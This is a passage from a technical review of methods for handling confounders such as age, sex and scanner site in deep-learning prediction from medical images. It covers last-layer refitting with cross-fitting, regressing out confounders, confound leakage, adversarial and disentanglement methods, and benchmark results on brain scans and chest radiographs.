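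Pfeuffer and colleagues suggest that a developer might remove the mediated effect of some variables but only control for others.

### Why uncorrelated predictions can still be biased

Many removal methods aim for predictions that are uncorrelated with the confounder, but Pfeuffer and colleagues show that such predictions can still contain omitted variable bias.

Take the methods that first train a network without Z and then subtract whatever Z can predict of its output. In the worked example, the network has learned 1.5 S. The average of 1.5 S for a given Z is 0.75 Z, so the corrected prediction is

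1.5 S − 0.75 Z = 1.5 (S − 0.5 Z).

This has no correlation with Z at all. It is also one and a half times the residual effect. The network learned too steep a slope on S because Z was missing, and subtracting a multiple of Z afterwards does not make the slope any less steep. In general (Proposition 2 of the preprint), the result is the residual effect plus a leftover,

E[f_Z(Z) | X] − E[ E[f_Z(Z) | X] | Z ].

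The leftover is zero if the image reveals Z completely, since both terms then equal f_Z(Z). It is also zero if the image contains no information about Z. Most medical images reveal Z partly.

Other methods impose the condition during training, so the network must learn a function of the scan alone whose average is zero at every value of Z. The direct effect does not meet this condition, because its average at a given Z is the mediated effect. The residual effect does meet it, but calculating it requires Z, which the network does not receive. The network therefore learns the permitted function closest to the biased estimate. According to Proposition 3, this function is neither the direct nor the residual effect whenever part of the image's effect is mediated.

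In the worked example, suppose that the scan shows only S, and that S and Z are jointly normal. A prediction of a × S then averages 0.5a × Z at a given Z, which is zero for every Z only if a is zero. Nonlinear functions of S fail as well, so the network must give everyone the same prediction even though it measures S perfectly.

Proposition 3 does not apply when nothing is mediated, as in the reweighted turtle photographs from the first section. In brain scans, weighting can balance age across diagnoses, but it cannot stop age from changing the brain.

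### Why training both parts together fails

The obvious way to include Z is to feed the scan to a network and Z to a small extra term, add their outputs, and train both together. This works with unlimited data, but with the few thousand scans of a typical medical study, it often splits the prediction incorrectly between the network and the extra term.

A large network can reproduce the age of every person in its training set, if necessary by memorising which scan belongs to whom. The image part can then add any multiple of age to its output while the extra term subtracts the same multiple. The sum and the training error stay the same, so the training data cannot determine how the effect of age should be split between the two parts. Statisticians call this *concurvity*, the equivalent for curved functions of a regression's inability to separate two variables that move together.

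A linear last layer can match any list of ages exactly if it has at least as many independent features as there are people in the training set. The brain network that Pfeuffer and colleagues use has 2,048 features, so its last layer could in principle fit the ages of 2,048 people without any change to the backbone's weights.

Concurvity in a small sample can occur even when the image does not show Z, unlike the ambiguity described in the first section. More data will remove the concurvity, because memorised ages do not carry over to new people.

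The combined output can be fine even when its two parts are wrong, so a developer who only wants predictions for similar patients might never notice the error. It appears once the developer averages over Z or examines the image term alone.

In simulations, joint training converged on the correct image term but needed more data than the method described below. Its error was also higher at every sample size when Pfeuffer and colleagues varied the backbone from about 9,000 to 531,000 parameters. Some of this gap may come from the tuning, because joint training reacted erratically to changes in backbone size. An existing alternative, semi-structured networks, resolves the ambiguous split by removing everything that Z can explain from the image features. This also removes the mediated effect, leaving the residual effect.

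### Refitting the last layer

Pfeuffer and colleagues instead train the backbone without Z and bring Z in only when fitting the last layer, which has far fewer coefficients to determine. With two folds, the procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the training participants into two halves, A and B.
2. Train a network on A to predict the outcome from the scans. Keep the backbone, freeze it, and discard the last layer.
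3. Run the scans of B through the backbone to get a list of features for each person.
4. Within B, subtract from each feature, and from the outcome, the part that Z predicts.
5. Fit a *ridge regression* from what is left of the features to what is left of the outcome. This is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, which keeps the fit stable when there are many features and few people. Choose the strength of the penalty on separate validation data.
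6. Apply the resulting coefficients to the original features, with nothing subtracted. This gives the image term. Then fit the effect of Z to the part of the outcome that the image term leaves unexplained.
7. Swap A and B, repeat, and average the two models.
8. For a new scan, average the predictions over the values of Z in the training data.

In the worked example, subtracting what Z predicts from the image content S leaves S − 0.5 Z. Z predicts 1.5 Z of the outcome S + Z, so subtracting that also leaves S − 0.5 Z. Regressing the outcome remainder on the image remainder gives a slope of exactly 1. Multiplying the original S by this slope gives the correct image term, and the rest of the outcome is Z. The removal method that produced 1.5 (S − 0.5 Z) also subtracts what Z predicts, but only after it has estimated the slope incorrectly as 1.5.

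The two halves have to be separate because a backbone can memorise the outcomes of the people it was trained on. In the extreme case, one of its features equals Y for everyone in A. A last layer refitted on A would give all the weight to that feature and none to Z, so the image term would contain the whole effect of the confounder. The memorised outcomes don't help in B. Splitting the data leaves only half for each step, but swapping the halves, which is called *cross-fitting*, makes up for most of that loss. With three folds, the backbone trains on two thirds of the data at a time.

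Cross-fitting comes from *double machine learning*, a method economists use to estimate the effect of one variable while a flexible model accounts for many others. *DoubleMLDeep* (2024) applies it with pictures and text among the controls. For instance, a product's photograph is a decent indicator of its quality, which is hard to record directly. Pfeuffer and colleagues instead treat the image as the object of interest and the recorded variable as the control.

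Since f_Z averages zero, averaging the prediction for a numerical outcome over Z gives b₀ + f_X(X). For a yes-or-no outcome, the model adds the terms as log-odds and then converts the sum to a probability, but a higher image term still gives a higher averaged probability. The AUC of the averaged predictions therefore depends only on the image term and is a direct test of whether the correction worked.

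### Simulated images

In a simulation the true image term is known, so an estimate can be compared with it. Pfeuffer and colleagues generated images of 20 by 60 pixels made of strips of varying brightness. Some strips varied with the confounder but did not affect the outcome, as a pure shortcut would. Others varied with the confounder and also affected the outcome, creating a mediated effect. One strip affected the outcome but was unrelated to the confounder. The training sets ranged from 400 to 25,600 images, with 50 independent runs for each setting.

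The refitted model's estimate of the image term approached the truth as the data grew, at the same rate whether the confounder's direct effect was weak or strong. For networks without Z, the error levelled off at a value that increased with the confounder's effect. A network that subtracted Z's influence after training had the same problem with the residual effect, as Proposition 2 predicts. The refit also worked for yes-or-no outcomes, though it needed more data, and for a confounder with a wave-shaped effect, provided that the model allowed for a curve.

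With more confounders, the estimate converged more slowly but still to the correct value. When the strips encoded the confounder perfectly, the estimate of the direct effect never converged. A regression can separate the effect of an image from that of age only by comparing people whose scans look alike but whose ages differ, and with perfect encoding no such people exist. The residual effect was unaffected, because subtracting everything that Z explains also removes the part that could be attributed to either the image or Z. Random errors in the recorded confounder left some of the bias in place however large the sample was.

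These simulations favoured the method in one respect. The strips that mattered were about as easy to see as the strips that served as shortcuts, and by default all had effects of the same size. In a brain scan, the signs of a disease may be much fainter than those of age.

### The UK Biobank test

The real scans come from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Pfeuffer and colleagues used 14,617 participants for training and 4,505 for testing. The task was to identify high alcohol consumption from a structural MRI scan.

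The confounding in this experiment was synthetic. The researchers invented participants by drawing a sex and an age at random, then drew each one's alcohol consumption from a formula that included both. They replaced each invented participant with the most similar real one and used that person's scan. In the confounded training sets, the formula multiplied the odds of high consumption by about 7.4 from one sex to the other, and divided them by the same factor for each increase of roughly one standard deviation in age. The researchers treated sex as the signal the network should learn and age as the confounder. In the balanced training sets and the 2,500 test cases, age had no effect on consumption.

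A network trained on balanced data reached an AUC of about 0.70. Training on confounded data without controlling for age reduced the AUC to about 0.62, because the network had learned to use age, which was not predictive in the test data. Refitting the last layer with age as an input and then averaging over age recovered most of the loss, but only when the backbone and the last layer were trained on different people. When both were trained on the same 5,000 people, the correction largely failed, as one would expect if the backbone had partly memorised its training set. Using three folds gave more consistent results than using two.

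A small gap to the balanced network remained. In a separate check, halving the backbone's training data did not explain it. Pfeuffer and colleagues suspect that the real alcohol labels already carried some information about age and sex, beyond what the resampling introduced, and that the resampling repeated some rare participants many times, such as older women who drink heavily.

The experiment shows less than a reader might infer from the headline numbers. Because the odds differ by a factor of 7.4 between the sexes, a model that recognised sex perfectly and nothing else would score about 0.73. The balanced network scored close to that, at 0.70, so it had mostly learned to tell men from women. When the researchers controlled for sex as well as age, most of the predictive power disappeared, as it should have. The experiment shows that the refit can keep one conspicuous feature of a brain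 scan while neutralising another, but it did not test whether the refit preserves a subtle sign of disease.

The experiment also did not test some of the theory. Age and sex were independent among the invented participants, so age mediated little or none of the intended signal, and the direct and residual effects would have been nearly the same. The researchers did not run a removal method on these data for comparison. Age and the outcome were not associated in the test set, which is the case where averaging over a confounder works best.

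*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026), a different paper by an overlapping group, examined natural confounding in the same data. The researchers trained a network to distinguish binge drinkers from controls among UK Biobank participants, without manipulating the sample. The network was right 60.0% of the time, where chance is 50%, and their method identified sex as a shortcut. Once they balanced the sexes, accuracy fell to 53.3%. If this is typical, correct adjustment on natural data will often lower accuracy and show that the image had little to contribute. The earlier recovery from 0.62 was possible because the researchers in that experiment had planted a strong second signal for the network to find.

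No independent group appears to have replicated the refitting method, and nobody has yet reported how it performs with a naturally occurring confounder.

### If the effects do not add up

In the additive formula, a given change in the brain contributes the same amount at every age. Suppose that each millimetre of shrinkage in some region actually adds 1 point to a risk score in people under 60 and 3 points in people over 60. An additive model must use one value for both groups. If the amount of shrinkage varies equally in both groups and 90% of the training participants are under 60, it will learn 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 points, which is nearly right for the younger group but far too low for the older one.

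The model would then do badly at a clinic for elderly patients. Averaging over the clinic's own distribution of Z cannot fix the slope, because in an additive model with a numerical outcome, a new distribution of Z shifts every prediction by the same amount.

The preprint's experiments don't test the additivity assumption. The simulated outcomes were sums of an image part and a confounder part, and the formula used to resample the UK Biobank data was additive in log-odds. Pfeuffer and colleagues leave interactions between image and confounder to future work. A developer could look for them by refitting the last layer separately for younger and older participants, or by adding products of age and the image features, and then checking whether predictions on held-out people improve. Both options need more data because they multiply the number of coefficients.

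When a model predicts the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome, leaving out a variable that is unrelated to the image makes the image's effect look too small. This does not happen with a numerical outcome. Suppose a finding on a scan raises the log-odds of a disease from 0 to 2, and an unrelated variable adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability. People with the finding then have log-odds of 4 or 0, or probabilities of 0.98 and 0.50. These average 0.74, which is equivalent to log-odds of about 1.05. People without the finding have an average probability of 0.50, or log-odds of 0. A model that omits the variable therefore estimates the finding's effect as 1.05, about half its true size.

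The method also depends on which variables the developer chooses. Supplying every recorded variable by default is unsafe because some are consequences of the outcome, such as a blood test for liver damage in a study of alcohol misuse. Controlling for that test would attribute differences caused by misuse to the test, and would distort the image term. *Double machine learning and automated confounder selection* shows that ordinary double machine learning is very sensitive to even a few such "bad controls", and that the resulting bias depends on how the variables cause one another. The refit uses the same kind of adjustment, so it probably has the same weakness.

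### Shortcuts throughout the network

A more basic objection is that the last layer may be the wrong place to intervene. If the backbone never learned to detect the relevant content, no choice of last-layer weights can make up for that.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to a shortcut. Their three tasks used different cues: a digit stamped in the corner of small photographs, the land or water background behind birds, and gender in celebrity portraits classified by hair colour. For each task they built a clean training set, in which the cue was unrelated to the label, and a skewed one, in which they altered 127 of every 128 images so that the cue matched the label. They divided each of four types of network into six consecutive blocks, the last of which was the final linear layer.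 Then they trained some blocks on clean data and others on skewed data, and tested the networks on clean images.

They conclude that no single block is responsible. With a clean backbone, a last layer trained on skewed data barely picked up the shortcut. It produced less than 1% of the extra errors that a fully skewed network made for the digits and the birds, and up to 18% for hair colour. So the backbone has to encode the cue before the last layer can rely on it.

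The opposite combination, a backbone trained on skewed data and a last layer trained on clean data, matters more for the refit. It removed 67% to 88% of the extra errors in networks that started from pretrained weights. A ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, misclassified 2.1% of the birds after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. With the skewed backbone and a clean last layer, the error rate works out to about 7.4%. So although the study locates shortcuts throughout the network, its results also imply that changing the last layer can undo most of the harm. The other 12% to 33% of the extra errors are due to what Tsoy and Konstantinov call forgetting, meaning the backbone no longer represents some of the relevant content in usable form.

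These percentages are only a rough guide to brain scans. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained the last layer on data without the correlation, whereas Pfeuffer and colleagues fit theirs to confounded data and rely on the supplied Z to account for the correlation. If a cue matched the label in almost every image, very few images would help tell the two apart.

Other studies differ on how much a backbone retains. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) argued that networks learn the relevant features even when their predictions rely on a shortcut, so retraining the last layer on a small, balanced set of images is enough. *Complexity Matters* (2024) supports this as long as the shortcut is not perfectly reliable, but adds that an easy shortcut makes the network learn the relevant features more slowly. That could be a problem in medical imaging, where developers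 commonly stop training early to prevent memorisation.

Rane and colleagues offer some evidence from skin images that the decisive difference comes late in the network. They pasted a microscope-lens artefact into 40% of the melanoma images in one training set and compared a network trained on that set with one trained on clean images. When the artefact was present in the test images, both networks encoded it in their early layers. It faded out over the last few layers of the clean network, but in the other network it still accounted for a large share of the variation up to the prediction.

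*Freeze then Train* (2022) reports that training can leave the backbone with worse features than it had after pretraining if the relevant features predict the label less reliably than the shortcut does. Brain scans probably meet that condition, since age and sex are easy to detect and the effects of drinking are faint and differ between people.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined individual features in a network that classifies skin lesions. In their training data, nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. They retrained the last layer on a balanced set of 240 images, after pasting patches into some of the malignant ones. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64% to 86%, but accuracy on benign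 lesions without a patch fell from 94% to 78%. Some of the features the new last layer relied on responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one.

Their figures also show that, after retraining, the network recognised 99% of the malignant lesions with a pasted patch but a much smaller share of those without one. This is another warning sign, because the network may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

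Pfeuffer and colleagues accept part of the objection. They agree that if the backbone's features are not rich enough, this limits how well the refit can approximate the direct effect. But they maintain that the correction for omitted variable bias does not depend on how rich the features are, and they note that their simulation results hardly changed with the number of features, unless it was very small.

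This reply holds if the features keep the relevant content separate from the confounder. Suppose the image in the worked example shows both S and Z, and the backbone, trained to predict Y, has combined them into the single feature S + Z. The outcome is also S + Z, so a last layer that receives this feature and the supplied Z will fit the data perfectly by giving the feature a weight of 1 and Z a weight of 0. The image term then contains the entire shortcut, and averaging over the supplied Z changes nothing because its weight is 0. If age stopped affecting the outcome, this model would make the same errors as one that had never received age.

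The skin network's mixed features resemble this case. A brain network with 2,048 features has more room to keep age and sex separate, especially if it starts from pretrained weights and training changes them only a little. The very low learning rate in the UK Biobank experiment suggests that the weights changed little, and the recovered AUC indicates that age and sex remained separable. A developer worried about a fainter signal could also refit the last layer on the pretrained backbone, before any training on the confounded data, and test which backbone gives the better image term on a balanced test set.

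## Brain and chest images: removing the confounder instead of supplying it

One advantage of removing age rather than supplying it is that the network needs only the image when a new patient arrives. A model that takes age as an input also needs the patient's age or a sensible distribution of ages to average over.

The other advantage of removal is that it takes out the mediated effect, which is sometimes desirable. Suppose poor patients get treatment late, late treatment leaves damage visible on a scan, and a model uses the scan to predict who would benefit from an operation. The damage is real, so it is part of the image's direct effect. A health service might still decide that nobody should lose a place on the waiting list because of it. Supplying income to the model would leave the damage's effect on the prediction in place.

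### Regressing site and sex out of brain scans

Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017), in *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, compared the two approaches directly on two prediction tasks. The first was to predict scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test used to assess dementia, with sex as the confounder. The second was to predict age, with the hospital that did the scan as the confounder.

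The first task used 400 people from a study of Alzheimer's disease, and the second used 272 healthy people over 47, scanned at either Guy's Hospital or Hammersmith Hospital. Across each full group, the confounder had no significant association with the outcome. The researchers split each group in half and drew small training sets from one half. In the first task, each training set had 100 people, and the men had higher scores. In the second, each had 80 people, and those scanned at Guy's were older. The researchers tested on the whole of the other half, where these associations were absent. Each task had eight training sets.

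All the models were linear in the scan's grey-matter values, which numbered 157,026 per person in the first task and 210,539 in the second. One model used the image alone. For another, the researchers *regressed out* the confounder, meaning they fitted each image value on the confounder and kept only what the fit didn't explain. A third took the confounder as an extra input and was given each person's actual value at test time. The last used the image alone but weighted the training examples as Makar and colleagues do.

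| Mean squared error | Test score | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 8.02 | 30.1 |
| Confounder regressed out | 7.94 | 31.7 |
| Confounder added as an input | 8.43 | 31.5 |
| Image only, weighted | 8.02 | 29.9 |

Predicting the average for everyone would give errors of about 11 and 66, so all four models learned something. But adding the confounder was worse than ignoring it in both tasks. Regressing it out was slightly better in one task and the worst option in the other. The differences are small, and Rao and colleagues tested the models for significance only against chance, not against each other. Every model did better when its training set lacked the association.

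They attribute the poor result of adding the confounder to models of the wrong form, combined with training images that were unrepresentative of the population. A simpler reason would also apply to a model of the right form. The researchers had selected the training sets so that people at Guy's were older, and the model could learn this from the hospital input. This age difference no longer held in the test data, yet they still entered each person's actual hospital. The last row of the first section's table shows this situation, where entering the actual value does worst.

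An invented example shows why both remedies can do worse than no remedy. Suppose that a scan gives a reading of a person's age, and that the scanner at Guy's adds 4 years to every reading. In the training set, people at Guy's are also 6 years older on average. Ages within each hospital have a standard deviation of 8 years, and so do the random errors in the readings, so each extra year in the reading is worth only about half a year in the prediction. Now take two new people of the same age, one at each hospital:

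- The image-only model predicts that the person at Guy's is about 2 years older, which is half of the scanner's 4.
- Regressing out the hospital subtracts the whole 10-year difference between the hospitals' training readings, although 6 of those years were real. The new reading from Guy's is then 6 years too low, and the prediction is 3 years too low.
- A model with the hospital as an input ought to subtract 2 years for Guy's, to cancel the scanner's effect. But the readings capture only half of the 6-year age difference in the training set, so the model credits the other 3 years to the hospital. On balance it adds 1 year, and the person at Guy's comes out 3 years too old.

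The real results resemble the example. Regressing out the confounder shifted the errors in the opposite direction from the bias in the training sets, which Rao and colleagues call overcompensation. Adding the confounder amplified the original shift. The overcompensation was probably milder than in the example, because they estimated the adjustment from training and test scans together.

Averaging over the hospital would bring the gap in the example back to 2 years. It removes the false 3 years, but also the useful correction for the scanner. Both weighting the data and supplying the hospital would bring the gap to zero, because the weighted training set has no age difference between hospitals, so the model can learn only the scanner's effect from the hospital input. Rao and colleagues derived a weighted model that includes the confounder, but in their main experiments applied the weights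 only to the image-only model.

They also give an example in which nothing should be removed. If a drug relieves depression and also changes the brain, the drug's association with depression will hold in future patients, so traces of the drug in a scan are legitimate evidence.

### How regressing out can add the confounder

*Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) shows that removing a confounder can make predictions more accurate, because the removal procedure itself adds information about the confounder to the features. Accuracy on similar data should normally fall, since the model loses a useful cue.

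Regressing out a yes-or-no confounder subtracts each feature's group average from the values of the people in that group. Suppose the confounder is depression, and a feature that is always 0 or 1 averages 0.50 among depressed people and 0.52 among everyone else. Subtracting these averages leaves depressed people with values of −0.50 or 0.50 and the others with −0.52 or 0.48. The "cleaned" feature now identifies every depressed person, although the original was almost useless for predicting depression.

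A linear model can't exploit this because the two groups now have the same average, but a decision tree can split people at a threshold between 0.48 and 0.50. Rounded measurements have the same problem as features with two values. In continuous features with skewed or two-peaked distributions, the subtraction can shift one group's values into a gap between the other group's values.

Hamdan and colleagues found that regressing out confounders caused a serious problem in a model that diagnoses attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from speech recordings. The data covered 126 people, with 6,016 features each. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.71. After the researchers regressed out age, sex, education and a depression score, the AUC rose to 0.86. They then shuffled every feature among the participants, which destroys any real connection with ADHD,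 and regressed out the depression score. The AUC should have been 0.5, but it was 0.84. The improved model may therefore have been predicting ADHD mostly from the depression score, which was correlated with it.

Hamdan and colleagues did not test images. They found leakage with decision trees, random forests, small neural networks and one other non-linear method, but not with linear models. This suggests that leakage did not affect the scan models of Rao and colleagues and does not affect the refitted last layer in the previous section, which is also linear. A deep network that subtracts the confounder from its features and then passes them through more non-linear layers has more opportunity to exploit such traces. The shuffling test is an easy way to check for leakage, though Hamdan and colleagues show that it can miss cases.

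### Removing the confounder during training

Regressing age out of a brain scan voxel by voxel makes sense only if all the scans are aligned, so that a given position always shows the same part of the brain. In an ordinary photograph or radiograph, no single pixel has a stable relationship with age or sex, so these confounders have to be removed from the features the network learns, often during training.

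*Adversarial training* sets two parts of the system against each other. One classifier uses the backbone's features to predict the diagnosis, and a second classifier uses the same features to predict the confounder. The objective is

L = (diagnosis error) − λ × (confounder error),

where both errors are cross-entropies, which are low when a classifier gives the right answer a high probability, and λ sets the strength of the removal. The backbone and the diagnosis classifier minimise L, while the confounder classifier maximises it, which means making its own error as small as possible. The backbone can therefore gain only by producing features from which even a good classifier cannot tell the confounder. In practice, developers insert a *gradient reversal layer* between the backbone and the second classifier. It passes the features on unchanged but flips the sign of the training signal on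 the way back.

The method can fail when the confounder and the diagnosis are strongly correlated. Suppose half the patients have a disease, and disease and sex match in 95% of the training images. A backbone that detected the disease perfectly and nothing else would still let the second classifier predict sex with 95% accuracy. Its error would be 0.20, against 0.69 for a coin flip. L is then −0.20λ for this detector and 0.69 − 0.69λ for a backbone that ignores the image. Once λ exceeds about 1.4, ignoring the image gives the lower L. This is why Makar and colleagues weight the data before applying their penalty.

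In *Metadata Normalization*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues build regressing out into the network as a layer. For each batch of training images, the layer fits every feature f to the recorded variables X and passes on the remainder, f − Xβ. Later layers never receive the part of f that X predicts linearly. For new images, the layer reuses the β estimated during training but multiplies it by each patient's X, so the method needs the confounder at prediction time and lacks the first advantage of removal.

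The layer can overcorrect in the way that the hospital example did, so Lu and colleagues offer a version for confounders that are correlated with the label. It fits each feature to X and the label y together,

f = Xβ_X + yβ_y + r,

and subtracts only Xβ_X. In the hospital example it compares people of the same age, finds that the scanner adds 4 years, and subtracts 4 instead of 10. The gap between the hospitals disappears.

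But when a confounder affects the outcome, this version of the layer can add the confounder to a feature that didn't contain it. In the first section's worked example, the outcome was Y = S + Z. Among people with the same Y, a higher Z means a lower S, and the fit gives S = Y − Z. The coefficient on Z is −1, so subtracting its contribution turns S into S + Z. The version with labels therefore suits scanners, which change the image, better than age, which may change the risk.

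To test the layer, Lu and colleagues generated images of two classes that differed in a relevant region and in a confounding one. The classes overlapped, so a model using only the relevant region could reach at most 83.3% accuracy. An ordinary network reached 94.1%, which was possible only by using the confounder. With the new layer throughout the network, accuracy fell to 82.8% with batches of 1,000 images and 83.4% with batches of 2,000, both close to the limit. With batches of 200, the estimates of β were rougher and accuracy was 89.5%, so the network still partly relied on the confounder.

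The results on real brain scans were less clear. The network sorted people into four groups: healthy, mild cognitive impairment, HIV, and HIV with a cognitive disorder. The training scans came from three sources with different mixtures of patients, and the test covered the participants from one of them. Average accuracy over the four groups was 47.5%, compared with 45.6% for the same network with ordinary batch normalisation. Accuracy on healthy people rose from 9.6% to 41.7%, while accuracy on people with HIV fell from 62.2% to 32.4%. The features depended much less on the source of the scan, but diagnosis hardly improved overall.

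*Post-hoc orthogonalisation* applies the same subtraction once, to the features or predictions of a trained network. It takes little compute and works on a network someone else trained. But it needs the confounder for every new image, and predictions that are uncorrelated with the confounder can still contain omitted variable bias (see the previous section).

*Feature disentanglement* keeps the confounder but gives it a place of its own. The backbone produces two lists of features, z₁ and z₂. One classifier predicts the diagnosis from z₁, and another predicts the confounder from z₂. Training minimises

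(average error of the two classifiers) + λ × D(z₁, z₂),

where D measures how strongly the two lists depend on each other. The second classifier draws the confounder into z₂, and the penalty discourages copies of it in z₁. With a new image, the developer uses only z₁ and the diagnosis classifier, so there is no need to know the confounder.

### The 2026 benchmark

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared adversarial training, three kinds of disentanglement and rebalancing on three tasks:

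- In handwritten digits, the network had to separate 0–4 from 5–9, and the confounder was whether the strokes were thin or thick.
- In chest radiographs from CheXpert, it had to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the confounder was the patient's sex.
- In cross-sectional scans of the retina, it had to detect drusen, which are small deposits beneath the retina. The confounder was artificial, a filter that suppressed a narrow band of fine detail to imitate noise from the equipment.

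They selected the training images so that label and confounder matched in 95% of them. For example, nearly all patients of one sex had effusion, and almost none of the other did. The two labels were still about equally common, as were the two values of the confounder. In the hardest test, 95% of the images had the combinations that were rare in training. A network that recognised only the patient's sex would have an AUC of 0.95 on data like the training set and 0.05 on this test.

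The three kinds of disentanglement differ in how they calculate D. *Distance correlation* measures whether images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂. The *mutual information* estimate comes from an extra network trained to distinguish real pairs of z₁ and z₂ from shuffled ones. *Maximum mean discrepancy* compares the overall distributions of z₁ and z₂. To rebalance the data, the researchers repeated images with the rare combinations until the correlation was gone.

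| AUC after the correlation reversed | Digits | Effusion | Drusen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial training + rebalancing | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
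| Mutual information + rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy + rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Without correction, the effusion detector was slightly worse than chance. Müller and Berens conclude that distance correlation with rebalancing gave the most consistent results, and that combining the two strategies works better than rebalancing alone. The second conclusion depends mainly on the retinal scans, where the AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.98. For digits and effusion, the combination added only 0.01. The effusion scores varied by 0.04 to 0.05 between training runs, so a difference that small is not meaningful. In the one task with a naturally occurring medical confounder, repeating the rare images worked as well as any other method.

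Removing rebalancing from the combined method hurt far more than removing distance correlation. With distance correlation alone, the effusion detector scored only 0.49, and the arithmetic for adversarial training suggests why. If diagnosis and sex match in 95% of the images, a z₁ that captures the diagnosis and a z₂ that captures the sex must depend on each other, so penalizing that dependence works against the correct answer. Rebalancing removes that conflict. This explanation is incomplete, because mutual information should have the same difficulty, yet it reached 0.85 without rebalancing. Mutual information took 52 minutes on the radiographs, compared with 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing.

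Maximum mean discrepancy did worst of the three, which Müller and Berens suggest may be because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A more basic problem is that the formula in the paper doesn't measure dependence. It is zero whenever z₁ and z₂ have the same distribution, even if they are identical and therefore completely dependent. Consistent with this, a simple classifier could still predict stroke thickness from z₁ with 98% accuracy after training with this penalty and rebalancing.

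The same classifier shows how much of the confounder each method removed, on a test set where 50% is chance. For digits, it read stroke thickness from z₁ with 84% accuracy after rebalancing alone and 52% after distance correlation was added, but the AUC on the reversed test rose only from 0.97 to 0.98. For effusion, its accuracy in reading sex fell from 67% to 54%, with an equally small gain in AUC. For retinal images, its accuracy in detecting the filter fell from 80% to 55%, and this was the only case with a clear improvement. These results fit the earlier finding that a network can encode a variable without using it, and they imply that removing every trace of a confounder is often unnecessary.

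The benefit also depended on the strength of the confounding. When label and confounder matched in up to 85% of the digit images, no method improved much on the uncorrected network. At 95% most methods gained 0.05 to 0.10 in AUC, and at 98% the best gained 0.25 to 0.30. For retinal scans, the gains started at around 90% and reached 0.40 to 0.50 at 98%. When sex was the confounder, several methods already improved effusion detection at 70% to 85%. Adversarial training without rebalancing did worse on the radiographs above 90%, as one would expect if its penalty had begun to remove information about the diagnosis as well.

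When the correlation is mild, a developer may therefore gain little from any of these methods, at least for confounders like stroke thickness. The benchmark also used only two feature values each for the diagnosis and the confounder, and it dealt with one known confounder at a time. Müller and Berens warn that a network prevented from using one shortcut may switch to another.

### Learning the features from a different task

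Rebalancing needs at least a few images that break the pattern. If every patient with a disease is old and every patient without it is young, there are none to repeat. Supplying age doesn't help either, because age predicts the diagnosis perfectly. Once the refit in the previous section subtracts what age explains, nothing remains for the image to predict.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, tried an approach that works even in this extreme case. They studied 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a large hospital and first tested what a network could predict from a chest radiograph. The AUC was 0.96 for sex, 0.97 for a pacemaker and 0.91 for obesity, but only 0.72 for age (63 or over). In two much larger public collections, the AUC was 1.00 for sex, and 0.90 and 0.95 for similar age cut-offs. In one of those collections, a network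 could also predict whether the patient had Medicaid insurance, with an AUC of 0.70. The patient's age alone predicted this equally well, so the network may just have been estimating age.

They then built training sets in which heart failure, or pneumonia in the public collections, was perfectly correlated with one of these attributes. The test sets had no such correlation. Training on data skewed by sex, rather than on comparable unskewed data, lowered the AUC from 0.81 to 0.66 for heart failure. In the two pneumonia comparisons, it fell from 0.78 to 0.53 and from 0.82 to 0.63. Skewing the data by pacemaker made no clear difference, though few patients had pacemakers.

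As a remedy, Jabbour and colleagues had the network learn its features from other data. They trained it on the public radiographs, then on detecting pneumonia in the hospital's own patients, using data in which pneumonia was not correlated with the attribute. They then froze the backbone and fitted only a new last layer to the skewed heart failure data. The idea comes from how clinicians use the same signs, such as fluid in the lungs, to diagnose several diseases. When age was the shortcut, the AUC for heart failure was 0.84, compared with 0.66 for a network with all its layers trained on the skewed data.

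The test set had only 111 patients, and the confidence intervals for those two figures overlap slightly. Part of the gain might also come from training on more chest radiographs. But the extra images cannot explain all of it, because a network that was first trained on the same public radiographs and then had every layer retrained on the skewed data did worse. A network that skipped the pneumonia stage and had only its last layer retrained also did worse.

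This approach does not strictly remove the confounder, because the last layer can still use whatever the frozen features show about age. It works to the extent that training on pneumonia does little to make the network represent age clearly. It also supports the suggestion at the end of the previous section to refit the last layer on a backbone never trained on the confounded data.

The approach depends on finding a related task without the same bias. Jabbour and colleagues tested how strict this requirement is by blurring the images with one of two filters and varying the correlation between filter and pneumonia. Weak correlations did little harm. Strong correlations largely removed the approach's advantage for the two pairs of filters that a network could easily tell apart, but made little difference for the pair that was hard to distinguish.

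### What accuracy after a reversal can measure

Rao and colleagues, Jabbour and colleagues, and Müller and Berens all judge a model by its predictions once the correlation has disappeared or reversed. That is the right test for effusion, because a patient either has fluid around the lungs or doesn't, whatever their sex. Pfeuffer and colleagues, however, try to estimate how much the image itself contributes to an outcome, and this test measures that poorly.

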